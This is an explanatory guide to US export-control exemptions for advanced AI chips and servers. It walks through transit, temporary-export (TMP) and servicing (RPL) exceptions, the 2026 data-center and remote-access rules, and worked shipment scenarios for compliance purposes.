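# Verifying temporary-import and transit exemptions in AI chip export controls

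## What the exemptions are and why they are hard to check

Transit and temporary-import exemptions are standing permissions that let controlled goods cross a border without an individual license, provided the goods soon leave again. They cover cargo passing through a port on its way to another country, and equipment that travels for a test, a repair or a trade show and then returns home. When ordinary goods don't leave as required, the government loses a little import duty, but processors that train and run large AI models can end up with the buyers the controls are meant to exclude, and the authority that granted the exemption may never find out.

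### The chip and the rules that follow it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. An advanced AI chip is a data-center processor, or a server containing one, that BIS lists under entry 3A090 (chips), 4A090 (computers built around them) or a related entry ending in ".z". The ".z" entries cover products, such as encryption hardware, that have the same computing power but that BIS lists for other reasons.

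Whether a chip belongs there depends on two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Under the 2023 thresholds, set out in Mondaq's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related To Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*, a chip falls into the stricter class, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. That is about 16,000 TPP per chip, more than three times the 4,800 threshold, and about 128,000 for an eight-chip server, a common unit of sale.

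Nvidia designs these chips in California, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Other companies mount them on boards and build the servers in places including Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and Southeast Asia. The largest cloud companies buy directly from the server makers, while smaller customers tend to buy through distributors and resellers. By the time a server is installed, it may have crossed several borders and changed hands several times, often between firms with no American presence.

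Under BIS's *Part 734*, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover everything inside the United States, US-origin items anywhere, foreign-made items with more than a set share of controlled US content, and certain foreign-made "direct products" of US technology. A server built in Taipei from Taiwanese-made chips can therefore need a US license for a shipment that never enters the United States.

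BIS first restricted the sale of these chips to China in October 2022 and widened the rules a year later. BIS (2023) argued that AI models trained on them could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants the chips in order to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. By the autumn of 2026, the license requirement covered about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). It also covered companies anywhere in the world with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country in Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under US arms embargo. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 added further destinations and a control on data centers that serve such companies remotely (summarized in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

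### One server, several legal events

Suppose a factory in Texas sells an eight-GPU server to a data-center operator in Osaka. The server is exported when the plane carrying it leaves Dallas, because BIS defines an export as an actual shipment out of the United States "in any manner". The plane then stops at Incheon in South Korea. The server is in transit if it stays in the hold, and it is transshipped if handlers move it to another aircraft. In both cases BIS treats the shipment as an export to Japan, because an item that passes through other countries counts as an export to its destination.

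Legal systems define the end of transit differently. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the basic treaty of world trade, counts goods as in transit even if they are unloaded, warehoused and reloaded, as long as the whole journey begins and ends outside the country. American law is stricter. BIS's *Part 740* sets out the EAR's license exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship without an individual license if stated conditions are met. It lets cargo moving between two foreign countries cross the United States without a license if the cargo stays on the ship or aircraft that brought it and its papers did not originally consign it to the United States. Other conditions apply once the cargo is unloaded.

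A year later the Osaka operator sells the server to a company across town. The server doesn't cross a border, but the EAR still treat the sale as a transfer (in-country), which BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country. The first operator could also have made such a transfer by keeping the server and putting it to a different use.

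The new owner then lends the server for two months to a prospective customer in Riyadh who wants to test it. Japanese customs treats the shipment as a temporary export. Saudi customs treats it as a temporary import, meaning the server may enter on condition that it leaves again within a set time. The US government treats it as a re-export, a shipment from one foreign country to another, and BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* again treats the shipment as going to its final destination, regardless of any stops along the way. If the EAR require a license for that destination and customer, the Osaka owner needs either the license or an exception that applies.

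After two months, the server should be flown home. A close-out is the act or record that ends a temporary movement. It can be proof of return, onward export, destruction or a new license. If the server goes to a buyer in Shenzhen without authorization, that is diversion, which means delivering a controlled item to an unauthorized destination, user or use.

### Customs law and export control law

Customs law and export control law both apply at each of these borders, but they serve different purposes. Customs law protects revenue and the domestic market. It grants relief by waiving or suspending duty, either through temporary import or through in-bond movement, in which goods cross a customs territory without payment of duty and under a financial guarantee that they will leave. Export control law governs who ends up with the goods, and it grants relief by waiving the license requirement.

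| Movement | Customs law | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas to Osaka, sale | Export from the United States, import into Japan | Export to Japan |
| Stop at Incheon | Transit or transshipment, no Korean import duty | No separate event |
| Resale within Osaka | No event | In-country transfer |
| Osaka to Riyadh, two-month test | Temporary export from Japan, temporary import into Saudi Arabia | Re-export to Saudi Arabia |
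| Riyadh back to Osaka | Saudi temporary import ends | Re-export to Japan |
| Riyadh to Shenzhen instead | Saudi temporary import ends | Re-export to China, which needs its own authorization |

Saudi customs suspends duty on a temporarily imported server because the server is due to leave the country. Once it leaves, customs closes the file in the same way whether the server went home or to Shenzhen. An officer who stamps the papers has done nothing wrong, but the stamp is evidence only that the server left. Export control is meant to establish where the server went, and the customs interest ends at departure.

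Relief under one body of law therefore does not grant permission under the other. BIS's list of items subject to the EAR includes goods in transit through the United States and goods in a US foreign-trade zone, a site that customs law treats as outside the country for duty purposes. The two bodies of law are sometimes linked. The EAR exception for goods unloaded while in transit through the United States requires one of two specific customs entries, but even with the right entry, BIS bars use of the exception for items controlled on national security grounds if they are going to a country on the EAR's national security list.

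A shipment that complies with the EAR is still subject to foreign law, which can apply even to cargo that is only changing planes. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin, according to Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*.

### Why governments grant exemptions

Freedom of transit is an old principle of trade law, and landlocked countries depend on it. GATT Article V requires each member to let goods cross its territory by the most convenient international routes, free of customs duty and unnecessary delay. On its own, this rule would make it hard for a port state to delay a shipment of servers because it distrusts the consignee.

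Article XXI provides an exception that lets a member take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain circumstances. These include traffic in goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and an "emergency in international relations". A World Trade Organization panel examined the two articles together in 2019, after Ukraine complained that Russia had blocked its road and rail transit to Central Asia. The panel found for Russia, but rejected the argument by Russia and the United States that a panel may not review whether the claimed emergency exists. A state can easily defend stopping AI chips on their way to a military laboratory under these provisions. Stopping chips on their way to a commercial cloud company is more debatable, since the defense depends on reading "indirectly" broadly or treating the rivalry over AI as an emergency.

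The ATA Convention of 1961 created the ATA carnet, a temporary-admission document, valid for up to a year, that replaces separate customs declarations and deposits in each country visited. A national association, usually a chamber of commerce, guarantees the duty and tax if the goods stay in the country. The Istanbul Convention of 1990 combined this and other temporary-admission agreements. It lifts duties and import restrictions of an economic character, but expressly lets states apply restrictions on other grounds, including public security. A valid carnet for a server therefore does not replace an export license.

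The treaties serve ordinary commercial needs. A failed server may have to go back to a workshop in another country, an engineer may need to measure a prototype on equipment that only one laboratory has, and a seller may want to show a product at a fair. If companies had to apply and wait for a license for each trip, some of this work would stop and some would go to suppliers outside the controls. Companies made a broader version of this complaint about the 2022 chip rules. In comments that BIS summarized when it revised the rules, they predicted sharply higher compliance costs and warned that cautious small firms would give up legitimate trade. The comments covered the controls as a whole and gave no figures for temporary shipments, so they can't be used to estimate how much of the burden an exemption for repairs or trade fairs removes.

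By contrast, UN Security Council Resolution 1540, a binding resolution adopted in 2004, requires every state to maintain effective controls on the export, transit, transshipment and re-export of materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. GATT Article XXI expressly allows action under the UN Charter, so the resolution and GATT are compatible on paper. It is less clear whether the resolution covers AI chips. Its definition of "related materials" includes equipment that appears in multilateral arrangements or on national control lists and that could help in designing or producing such weapons. Washington can argue that the chips qualify, citing its own list and the weapons rationale behind it. A government that has never listed the chips can reasonably reply that the resolution offers a model for transit controls but does not specifically require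 it to apply them to servers.

### The checking problem

When an export needs a license, BIS reviews the application before the item ships. The applicant names the item, the end use and the parties, and under BIS's *§ 750.7 Issuance of licenses* the license authorizes only those. BIS relies on what applicants tell it, and an applicant can lie, but an official reads the names and can compare them with other information, attach conditions or refuse the license.

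Shippers decide for themselves whether a shipment qualifies for a license exception. BIS states in its opening section on exceptions that anyone who uses one certifies by doing so that the shipment meets the conditions. Some conditions, such as the item's classification or the stated destination country, concern facts on the day of shipment. But the condition that justifies a temporary-export exemption concerns what happens later. Goods exported under the temporary-export provisions of License Exception TMP must generally return within one year unless the work abroad consumes or destroys them, so a smuggler can make the same declaration as an honest exporter on the day the goods leave.

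A server that fails to return within the year generates no document. The December 2025 text of the paragraph on inspection, testing, calibration and repair abroad does not require anyone to notify BIS when an item leaves or returns. In the same section, BIS does require notice from news organizations that take equipment from the United States to Cuba, Russia and a few other places. They must email a packing list with the expected dates of departure and return, and BIS warns that enforcement officers may check the returns.

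The exemptions are harder to check when a shipment starts outside the United States. A company that ships from Texas must enter the exception's code on any electronic export filing the shipment requires, which gives US officials a record to search. An owner in Osaka who sends a server to Riyadh under the same exception makes no such filing in Washington, but must still keep records. BIS can stop a shipment at any stage and order it returned or unloaded at any port of call, but only if it knows the shipment exists. To confirm where a server ended up, US officers can carry out an end-use check, a visit to verify that the item is in the place and with the party the exporter declared. They need the host government's cooperation to do this abroad.

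The customs guarantee may not deter the diversion of AI servers, because the sum owed if they stay in the country is small. Many countries charge no duty on computers and semiconductors under the WTO's Information Technology Agreement of 1996, which leaves mainly value-added or sales tax, and the ATA Convention caps the guarantor's liability at the import charges plus ten percent. For a server worth $300,000 in a country with no duty and a 15 percent tax, the charges are $45,000 and the guarantor owes at most $49,500, about a sixth of the server's value. A buyer who cannot get the chips lawfully may well pay that much extra. The guarantor owes nothing if the server leaves for Shenzhen with its customs papers in order.

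Even a server that really is returned may come back without its original GPUs. Customs officers normally identify a server by its description and the serial number on its chassis, and a technician can take the GPUs out of the chassis. The server's return proves that the chips came back only if someone recorded which chips were in it when it left and checks inside again on arrival.

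## Deciding whether a chip shipment can use a US exemption

The exporter has to decide whether a server can leave without a license before anyone has to prove that it came back. This requires knowing what the item is, where it is going and who owns the companies involved. With those facts, the exporter can see whether the EAR require a license and, if they do, which license exceptions are still available.

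Under BIS's *Part 736*, a person may ship an item without a license unless the regulations state a requirement. It also sets out ten General Prohibitions, and a license exception can help with only some of them. According to BIS, exceptions can lift Prohibitions One, Two and Three, which mainly control listed items by destination, and Prohibition Eight, which concerns transit through certain countries. The shipper has to consult part 744 of the EAR for Prohibition Five, on end uses and end users, and part 746 for Prohibition Six, on embargoes.

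No exception applies to the remaining four prohibitions. One of them, Prohibition Ten, bars people from shipping, storing or servicing an item when they know that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. A workshop that knows a server reached its owner illegally therefore can't use the repair exception to fix it.

### Classifying the item

Classifying a finished data-center GPU or server usually means checking the manufacturer's stated export number against the performance thresholds, but memory and prototypes take more care.

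High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor, has its own entry, 3A090.c. Exporting it to Macau or a Group D:5 country requires a license. Exporting it to other countries in Groups D:1 (national security concern) and D:4 (missile technology concern) does not, provided that no end-use or embargo rule applies. An exporter of loose memory stacks may therefore need no exemption, while an exporter of complete servers to the same country has to keep checking whether one applies.

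Prototypes are difficult because BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips leaving a foundry fall under 3A090.a, the stricter class, unless the foundry or the company that packages and tests the chips overcomes that presumption. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a rule BIS issued in November 2026 narrowed the ways of doing so when the chip's designer is not "approved" or "authorized". Holland & Knight adds that a designer can't be "authorized" if its headquarters are outside Taiwan and Country Groups A:1 and A:5, which are lists of closer US partners. That excludes Israeli designers. If an Israeli company lacks "approved" status, its foundry may need a license to send engineering samples to a test house, wherever it is.

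### Finding the destination

Stops along the way don't change a shipment's destination, so a server flown from Dallas to Osaka through Singapore needs no license for Singapore, and one that stops in Osaka on its way to Shenzhen needs authorization for China. This applies only when there is a real destination beyond the stop. If a Texas company ships twenty servers to a distributor in Singapore that has not yet found buyers, the servers may leave Singapore within a month, but nobody can name another destination on the day of export. The exporter should therefore treat Singapore as the destination and the distributor as the recipient. If the distributor later finds a buyer in Jakarta, sending the servers there is a re-export that needs its own authorization.

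General Prohibition Eight bars shippers from sending an item through certain listed countries unless the item could lawfully go to the transit country itself, either under a license, under an exception or because no license is necessary. This can be a serious obstacle for an advanced AI chip, since few exceptions may be available for a listed transit country.

The list of countries is written into Prohibition Eight itself and doesn't follow the country groups, so China's place in D:5 doesn't put it on the list. The list has long named Russia, Belarus and other former Soviet states, along with a few countries such as Cuba and North Korea, but not China. A forwarder should confirm this in the current text before booking a connection through Shanghai. If China is still absent, a server bound for Tokyo can transit Shanghai without breaching Prohibition Eight, even though the controls are aimed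 mainly at China. A cautious exporter would choose another route anyway, because the cargo would spend several hours under the control of Chinese handlers and officials.

### Finding the headquarters of every party

The chip controls also apply to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever those companies are located. A Shenzhen firm's laboratory in Osaka meets this headquarters test, but a Saudi firm's laboratory there doesn't, because Saudi Arabia is in D:4 rather than D:5.

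To apply the test, the exporter has to look beyond the recipient's address and immediate owner to its ultimate parent, and has to check who is paying as well as who is receiving. Section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR requires a license for chips shipped "for an entity" that meets the headquarters test, and BIS read those words broadly in its explanation of the November 2026 rule. Holland & Knight reports that BIS considers a shipment to be "for" a Chinese company if that company bought the chips directly or indirectly, or if it is the exclusive or primary remote user of the data center that receives them, meaning that it uses more than 50 percent of the computing capacity. A shipment to a Malaysian data center with no Chinese shareholders can therefore require a license because of the data center's customers.

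BIS maintains that the section has meant this since 2023, according to a National Law Review analysis of the rule (2026), but that claim is open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier data-center deployments "significant but contestable".

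The disagreement affects repairs. If BIS is right, some servers now running in Southeast Asia arrived there in violation of the EAR, and Prohibition Ten may bar anyone who knows this from servicing them. No license exception would authorize the work. The owner of such a server would need to resolve its status with BIS before sending a failed board to a workshop. BIS has encouraged companies in this position to disclose violations voluntarily.

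The exporter also has to check every party to the transaction against the Unverified List, BIS's list of foreign parties whose legitimacy it has been unable to confirm. If any party is listed, BIS allows no license exception, even for a short repair trip to a country where the chip would otherwise qualify.

### Deciding whether the shipment needs a license

Until November 19, 2026, the destination requirement that BIS enforced for advanced AI chips covered countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of closer partners. The interim final rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" (Federal Register document 2026-23529) took effect that day and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so the text could still change.

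BIS chose the five countries because it sees a higher risk that chips sent there will be diverted. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), it will review license applications case by case. It will consider how well each country's export controls work and how closely its authorities cooperate with BIS. The Secretary of Commerce can designate more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). An exporter that regularly sends test shipments should therefore check the list of countries before each one.

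The requirement applies to shipments "to or within" the five countries, so a resale inside Malaysia now also needs a license or an exception. Under BIS rules, any exception that authorizes re-exports also authorizes such in-country transfers on the same terms.

An exclusion for American companies removes the five-country license requirement if the ultimate consignee or end user is headquartered in the United States, or has an ultimate parent that is, and the exporter files monthly reports under a new section, 743.10, identifying the parties and their ultimate parents. A cloud company based in Seattle can use the exclusion to equip its own data center in Singapore, so it has no reason to use a temporary exception with a return deadline. BIS will probably know more about that permanent delivery than about a server that an Osaka company lends abroad under TMP, because the lender files nothing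 with BIS.

#### The data-center control

The November rule also created section 744.24, which applies worldwide. It requires a license when the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that a chip is destined for a data center that gives companies meeting the headquarters test access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the sum for all the chips concerned. BIS counts linked data centers together if they operate as one pool. According to the National Law Review analysis, five of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, with 72 GPUs each, exceed the threshold.

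The threshold applies to what the data center provides, regardless of the shipment's size. Suppose a data center already rents six GB200 racks to a company in Shanghai, and one of its GPU boards fails and goes to Taiwan for repair. When the workshop returns the board, it is shipping to a data center above the threshold, so it needs a license if it knows about the Shanghai customer. The National Law Review analysis lists no license exceptions under section 744.24, so the repair exception can't authorize the return.

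Under this section, BIS expects the exporter to obtain information about the data center's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data center will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter has knowledge unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

The control does not cover computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks products for shoppers, if the person relying on this exclusion reports to BIS. Data centers that were already serving covered companies above the threshold must obtain a license by February 17, 2027 or "face future export restrictions".

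Even an exporter who needs no license may have to notify the recipient. For shipments on or after November 19, the notice must say that a later change to the restricted data-center use will require BIS authorization. Law firms differ on when the duty applies. Legal 500 describes it as covering shipments made "without a license", which would include those under a license exception. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) refers to transactions "without authorization", which could exclude them, because a license exception is a form of authorization. The notice is easy to send, so an exporter using TMP or RPL has good reason to include it and keep a copy.

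#### Goods already on the way

Goods that were en route when BIS published the rule may proceed under the earlier rules if the shipment is completed within 30 days, according to WilmerHale's summary, so the deadline is December 19, 2026. A server that left Texas for Bangkok on November 17 could qualify. A server that left Bangkok for repair in Taiwan in October and starts back in January normally would not, because its return is a new re-export to Thailand, and the workshop will need a license or an exception for it.

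### The filter on license exceptions

Once the exporter knows that a license requirement applies, it next checks section 740.2, which withdraws some or all license exceptions in particular circumstances. Paragraph (a)(9)(ii) sets the restriction for advanced AI chips. It applies to a shipment to or within a country in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6. It also applies to a shipment to a company that meets the headquarters test, wherever the company is. A Chinese company's subsidiary in an A:5 country such as Japan is therefore still covered, because the exclusion for A:5 and A:6 concerns only destinations.

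BIS's December 2025 text leaves the following exceptions for these shipments. It also named AIA, which the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule created, but the November 2026 rule removed AIA and kept ACM.

| Exception left by the filter | What it covers |
|---|---|
| TMP, paragraph (a)(6) only | Inspection, testing, calibration and repair abroad |
| RPL | Servicing and replacing parts and equipment |
| NAC and ACA | Certain less powerful chips and certain chips not meant for data centers |
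| GOV, paragraph (b) only | US government use |
| TSU, paragraphs (a) and (c) only | Operating technology and software, and software updates |
| HBM | Certain high-bandwidth memory |
| ACM | Certain manufacturing of advanced computing items |

The restriction on TMP removes most of what people use that exception for. Paragraph (a)(5), on exhibition and demonstration, is unavailable, so a vendor can't use TMP to take a server to a trade fair in Riyadh, even if it promises to bring the server home. The paragraph for tools that an employee carries abroad for work is also unavailable, as are the paragraphs in part (b), which cover foreign goods passing through the United States or entering it for a trade fair. A Taiwanese company that unloads a Riyadh-bound server in Los Angeles therefore can't use the transit paragraph to send it on.

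BIS added the headquarters wording to the filter in April 2024, together with ACA, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024). The published section doesn't give a date for the TMP clause or a reason for keeping (a)(6), and its source note refers readers to a separate list of amendments.

Other parts of section 740.2 suggest that the choice was deliberate and that BIS selects paragraphs of TMP according to the goods and the risk. For a group of items eligible for another exception, IEC, BIS leaves TMP available only under paragraphs (a)(3) and (a)(6). For certain lower-level goods going to Pakistan, it keeps the paragraphs on tools of trade and demonstrations but leaves out (a)(6).

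A plausible reason for exempting AI chips sent for testing or repair, but not for demonstration, is that equipment being tested or repaired usually already has an owner. If each of these shipments needed a license, a lawful owner could wait months with a broken machine. A demonstration shows a working server to someone who doesn't have one and may badly want it. But this reasoning has limits, since a workshop in a D:1 country can divert a server as easily as an exhibitor can.

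Before using any exception to ship an item controlled on national security grounds to Hong Kong, which BIS treats as part of China, the exporter must hold either a copy of the Hong Kong import license or a written statement from the Hong Kong government that no import license is needed. Such items can include servers in the ".z" entries. A similar condition applies to re-exports from Hong Kong, so an owner who sends a failed server out for repair has to consider the paperwork for both the outbound and return shipments.

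### The filter in the five countries and the UAE

The November rule created license requirements for five countries outside the groups named in the filter. Morrison Foerster describes them as additional to the countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5, and the National Law Review analysis places the new requirement in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A)(1). Under the filter's December 2025 wording, a server going to an independent Malaysian company would therefore need a license, but the shipment could still use any part of TMP whose conditions it met. For example, the company could receive the server for a demonstration under paragraph (a)(5) if it didn't meet the headquarters test.

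This wording may not have survived the rule. BIS had a reason to amend the filter in November, if only to delete the reference to AIA, and could have added the five countries at the same time. Adding them would make sense, because BIS imposed the license requirement in response to diversion, and an open demonstration paragraph would let servers into the same countries on a promise to return them. But BIS put the requirement in section 742.6 and did not move the countries into one of the D groups, which would have brought them under the filter automatically.

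An exporter should read paragraph (a)(9)(ii) in the current Code of Federal Regulations before relying on TMP for a trade fair in Singapore. If that paragraph doesn't name the five countries or refer to the new requirement, the demonstration paragraph is available. This matters less for testing and repair, because TMP (a)(6) and RPL are available if the filter doesn't apply to the five countries, and should still be available if BIS extended the existing filter without shortening its list.

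In July 2026, BIS (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates out of Country Groups D:3 and D:4 and into A:5. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains that BIS still kept the license requirement for advanced AI chips, except where the ultimate consignee and all end users are on a list of approved entities. The list included UAE government agencies, eight American technology companies and, for an initial 270 days, the Emirati companies G42 and Core42.

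Sources differ on whether the November rule added a license requirement for the UAE. Holland & Knight says it did, with an exception for preapproved entities. Morrison Foerster, Legal 500 and A&O Shearman describe the new destination requirements as covering the five other countries.

The July rule likely explains this. According to Mondaq, its regulatory text created the license-free path only for chips in the less strict class, 3A090.b. For the stricter class, 3A090.a, BIS described the same treatment only in the preamble, as a matter of enforcement. The regulations then still contained the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, which BIS had said it would not enforce. In November, BIS deleted that requirement and returned to one based on the D country groups. The UAE was no longer in D:4, so without specific wording, 3A090.a chips could have gone there without a license. A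 clause preserving the July policy would be new text but would change little for shippers, so one law firm could reasonably count it as a new requirement while others left it out.

On either account, an exporter should plan on needing a license for a UAE recipient that isn't on the approved list. But the filter's December 2025 wording no longer covers the UAE as a destination, because the country is now in A:5 and outside D:4, so the demonstration and transit paragraphs of TMP appear to be available. Mondaq reports that the July rule lifted restrictions on TMP for the UAE, but its detailed explanation concerns items controlled for chemical, biological or missile reasons. Treating that report as confirmation for AI chips would be risky without checking section 740.2 for a later amendment.

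### Four shipments

The Osaka owner wanted to lend a server to a prospective customer in Riyadh. The server falls under the advanced AI chip entries and Saudi Arabia is in D:4, so the re-export needs a license unless an exemption applies. The filter applies here and leaves only paragraph (a)(6) of TMP. Letting a customer try a server before buying it is a demonstration, which falls under (a)(5) instead. The owner therefore needs a license, even if the invoice calls the loan a "test".

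A Taiwanese manufacturer wants to show a new server at a trade fair in Singapore in January 2027 and fly it back to Taipei. If the chips inside are subject to the EAR, the shipment is a re-export to Singapore, which has required authorization since November 19. The manufacturer has no American parent and will keep possession of the server, so the exclusion for US companies doesn't apply. TMP (a)(5) may be available, but only if BIS left the five countries outside the filter. If the exhibitor were instead the Singapore subsidiary of a California company, it could probably receive the server without an exception, and the exporter would file the monthly report.

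The next case depends on the headquarters test. A company in Texas plans to send a server to a laboratory in Osaka for electrical measurements. Japan is in A:5, and an ordinary Japanese laboratory could receive the server without a license. But this one belongs to a group whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, so the filter applies just as it would in China. Paragraph (a)(6), which covers testing, remains available, but the exporter also has to clear the end-use and end-user rules in part 744, since section 744.23 separately covers shipments for companies of this kind. Until the exporter does so, it is unclear whether the shipment can use the exemption. Using a laboratory with a different owner would be much easier.

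In the last shipment, a Taiwanese workshop returns one GPU board to a data center in Kuala Lumpur. US law now requires a license to send the board to Malaysia, but the workshop can use RPL instead if the repair meets that exception's conditions. The workshop then has to ask who rents the data center's capacity. If companies with Chinese headquarters have access to more than 12 million TPP there, the workshop can't use RPL and needs a license. If the data center refuses to say, BIS presumes knowledge, and the workshop should hold the board until it has an answer.

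If no exception applies, an exporter can apply for a license, and the application may succeed even for China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau.

### Which exceptions are available

The table shows the rules as of December 2026. "Open" means the filter does not rule out the exception, but the exporter must still meet the exception's own conditions and clear part 744. The UAE column covers recipients not on the approved list. The last column applies in any country and overrides the others.

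| Exception | D:1, D:4 or D:5 (outside A:5 and A:6), or a company with headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or D:5 | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | UAE | Data center covered by section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMP (a)(6): inspection, testing, calibration, repair | Open | Open | Open | Closed |
| TMP (a)(5): trade fairs and demonstrations | Closed | Unclear; open on the December 2025 wording | Unclear; open on the December 2025 wording | Closed |
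| TMP (b): transit through the United States and onward shipment | Closed | Unclear; open on the December 2025 wording | Unclear; open on the December 2025 wording | Closed |
| RPL: servicing and replacement | Open | Open | Open | Closed |
| AIA and LPP | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |

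## Sending chips abroad for demonstration, testing or repair

An exporter that can use TMP or RPL still has to meet the exception's own conditions. Under TMP, these depend on why the exporter is sending the server abroad. A company that sends a server to a trade fair has to keep ownership and custody of it, but a company that sends one for testing or repair doesn't. Yet once the section 740.2 filter applies, TMP is available only for testing and repair. These conditions are as of December 2025. BIS amended part 740 again in November 2026, so exporters should check the current text of any paragraph they rely on.

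### What TMP allows for each purpose

Some servers need a license even for countries outside the filter. BIS (2024) restored the national security controls on the ".z" entries and gave the example of computers in entry 4A003, which need a license for every country except Canada. A server in that entry can therefore need a license for Japan, but an exporter shipping to an ordinary Japanese company can choose any paragraph of TMP.

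Paragraph (a)(1), on tools of trade, covers equipment that the exporter or its employees use abroad in their own work. An engineer might take a small GPU server to a customer's site to help commission a new cluster. BIS allows only "usual and reasonable" kinds and quantities. The company can ship the equipment separately, but no earlier than a month before the engineer leaves. The exporter or its employee must keep effective control of the equipment.

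BIS defines effective control as keeping physical possession of an item or securing it in a place such as a hotel safe, a bonded warehouse or a locked or guarded exhibition facility. The definition works well for a laptop or a measuring instrument, but it doesn't cover remote use. An exhibitor who locked a server in a cage and kept the only key would still have effective control, even while letting a customer in another country run jobs on it over the network.

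Paragraph (a)(5), on exhibition and demonstration, partly closes this gap by allowing no more use than an effective demonstration requires, so a month of a customer's training runs would be hard to defend. The exporter must own the server throughout, and the exporter, an employee or a designated sales representative must keep effective control of it. The server may stay at one site for up to 120 days after installation and debugging, unless BIS authorizes a longer stay. Because the limit applies to each site, a vendor could demonstrate the same server abroad for nearly a year by moving it between three sites. The export papers must name the exporter as ultimate consignee, in care of the person who will control the server abroad, so an inspector knows whom to ask.

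Under paragraph (a)(10), a US company may send components, parts, tools, accessories and test equipment to a foreign facility that it owns or controls. The facility must use them to make, assemble, test or modify other items. A chip designer could send GPU boards to its own laboratory in Japan for work on a new server, but probably not a complete server for the laboratory's everyday computing. The laboratory may not pass the boards on, even inside another product, without BIS's authorization.

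BIS covers testing and repair in one sentence. Paragraph (a)(6) lets goods go abroad for inspection, testing, calibration or repair anywhere outside Country Group E:1, which lists state sponsors of terrorism. The exporter doesn't have to own the server, keep control of it or limit how much the workshop uses it. Some of this is unavoidable, since a workshop needs to have a board to repair it. But BIS also doesn't define a test or set a separate time limit for testing. Technicians often test GPUs by running heavy workloads, which could look much the same to an outsider as a customer's training job.

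The paragraph also covers workshops and laboratories with Chinese owners. In April 2024, BIS amended section 744.23 so that exporters can use the exceptions left by the filter instead of getting the license that section requires for sending advanced AI chips to companies that meet the headquarters test. The Osaka laboratory with a Shenzhen parent could therefore receive the Texas company's server if no other end-use or end-user rule applies. On the same reading, the Texas company could also send the server directly to Shenzhen.

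### Orders, deadlines and extensions

An exporter can't use any of the paragraphs on temporary exports if it has already received an order to acquire the item, knows the item will stay abroad longer than allowed, or is sending it for later lease or rental. BIS gives a purchase order as its example of an order and doesn't address letters of intent. If a visitor to a trade fair decides to buy the server on display, the vendor needs a new license for the sale or an existing one that authorizes direct shipment of the same items to that buyer.

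Otherwise, the item must return "as soon as practicable" and within one year, either to the United States or to the foreign country it came from. If a workshop finishes a repair in three weeks and keeps the server for another ten months, the owner meets the one-year limit but has probably broken the "as soon as practicable" requirement.

An exporter that wants to keep an item at its temporary location for more than a year must apply for a license at least 90 days before the year ends. For a server that left Texas on March 1, 2026, the deadline was December 1. The application must give the export date, a short description of the product and the reason for the extension. BIS can extend the stay to a total of four years from the first shipment. After that, the exporter needs the same kind of license as for a permanent export.

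Under TMP, an item destroyed during work abroad doesn't have to return, but TMP doesn't specify what evidence of the destruction the exporter needs. For firearms, BIS's *Part 758*, which covers export filings, requires both the sender and the workshop to document the destruction if the workshop destroys a firearm during a repair under (a)(6).

### Replacement parts and serviced goods under RPL

TMP can cover shipping a broken server to a workshop for repair. RPL covers returning serviced goods to their owner and shipping replacement parts and, in some cases, whole replacement units.

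#### Parts

For parts, BIS allows only one-for-one replacement. A supplier may send one working GPU board for each defective or worn one, but the new board may not improve the server's performance, so the supplier can't replace an H100 with Nvidia's newer and faster B200. The part must be for immediate repair, so a supplier can't use RPL to build up a stock of spares abroad. It may, however, replenish spares that BIS authorized with the original equipment.

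BIS counts a circuit board with its components as a part but excludes major subsystems made up of several such assemblies. A single GPU module probably qualifies as a part, but a baseboard that carries all eight of a server's GPUs, and nearly all of its computing power, may not.

The supplier must ensure that the defective part is either destroyed abroad or promptly returned, normally to the supplier or to a foreign firm under the supplier's effective control. BIS doesn't define "promptly" in days. Without this condition, a data center could keep the old board, have it repaired elsewhere and end up with two working boards.

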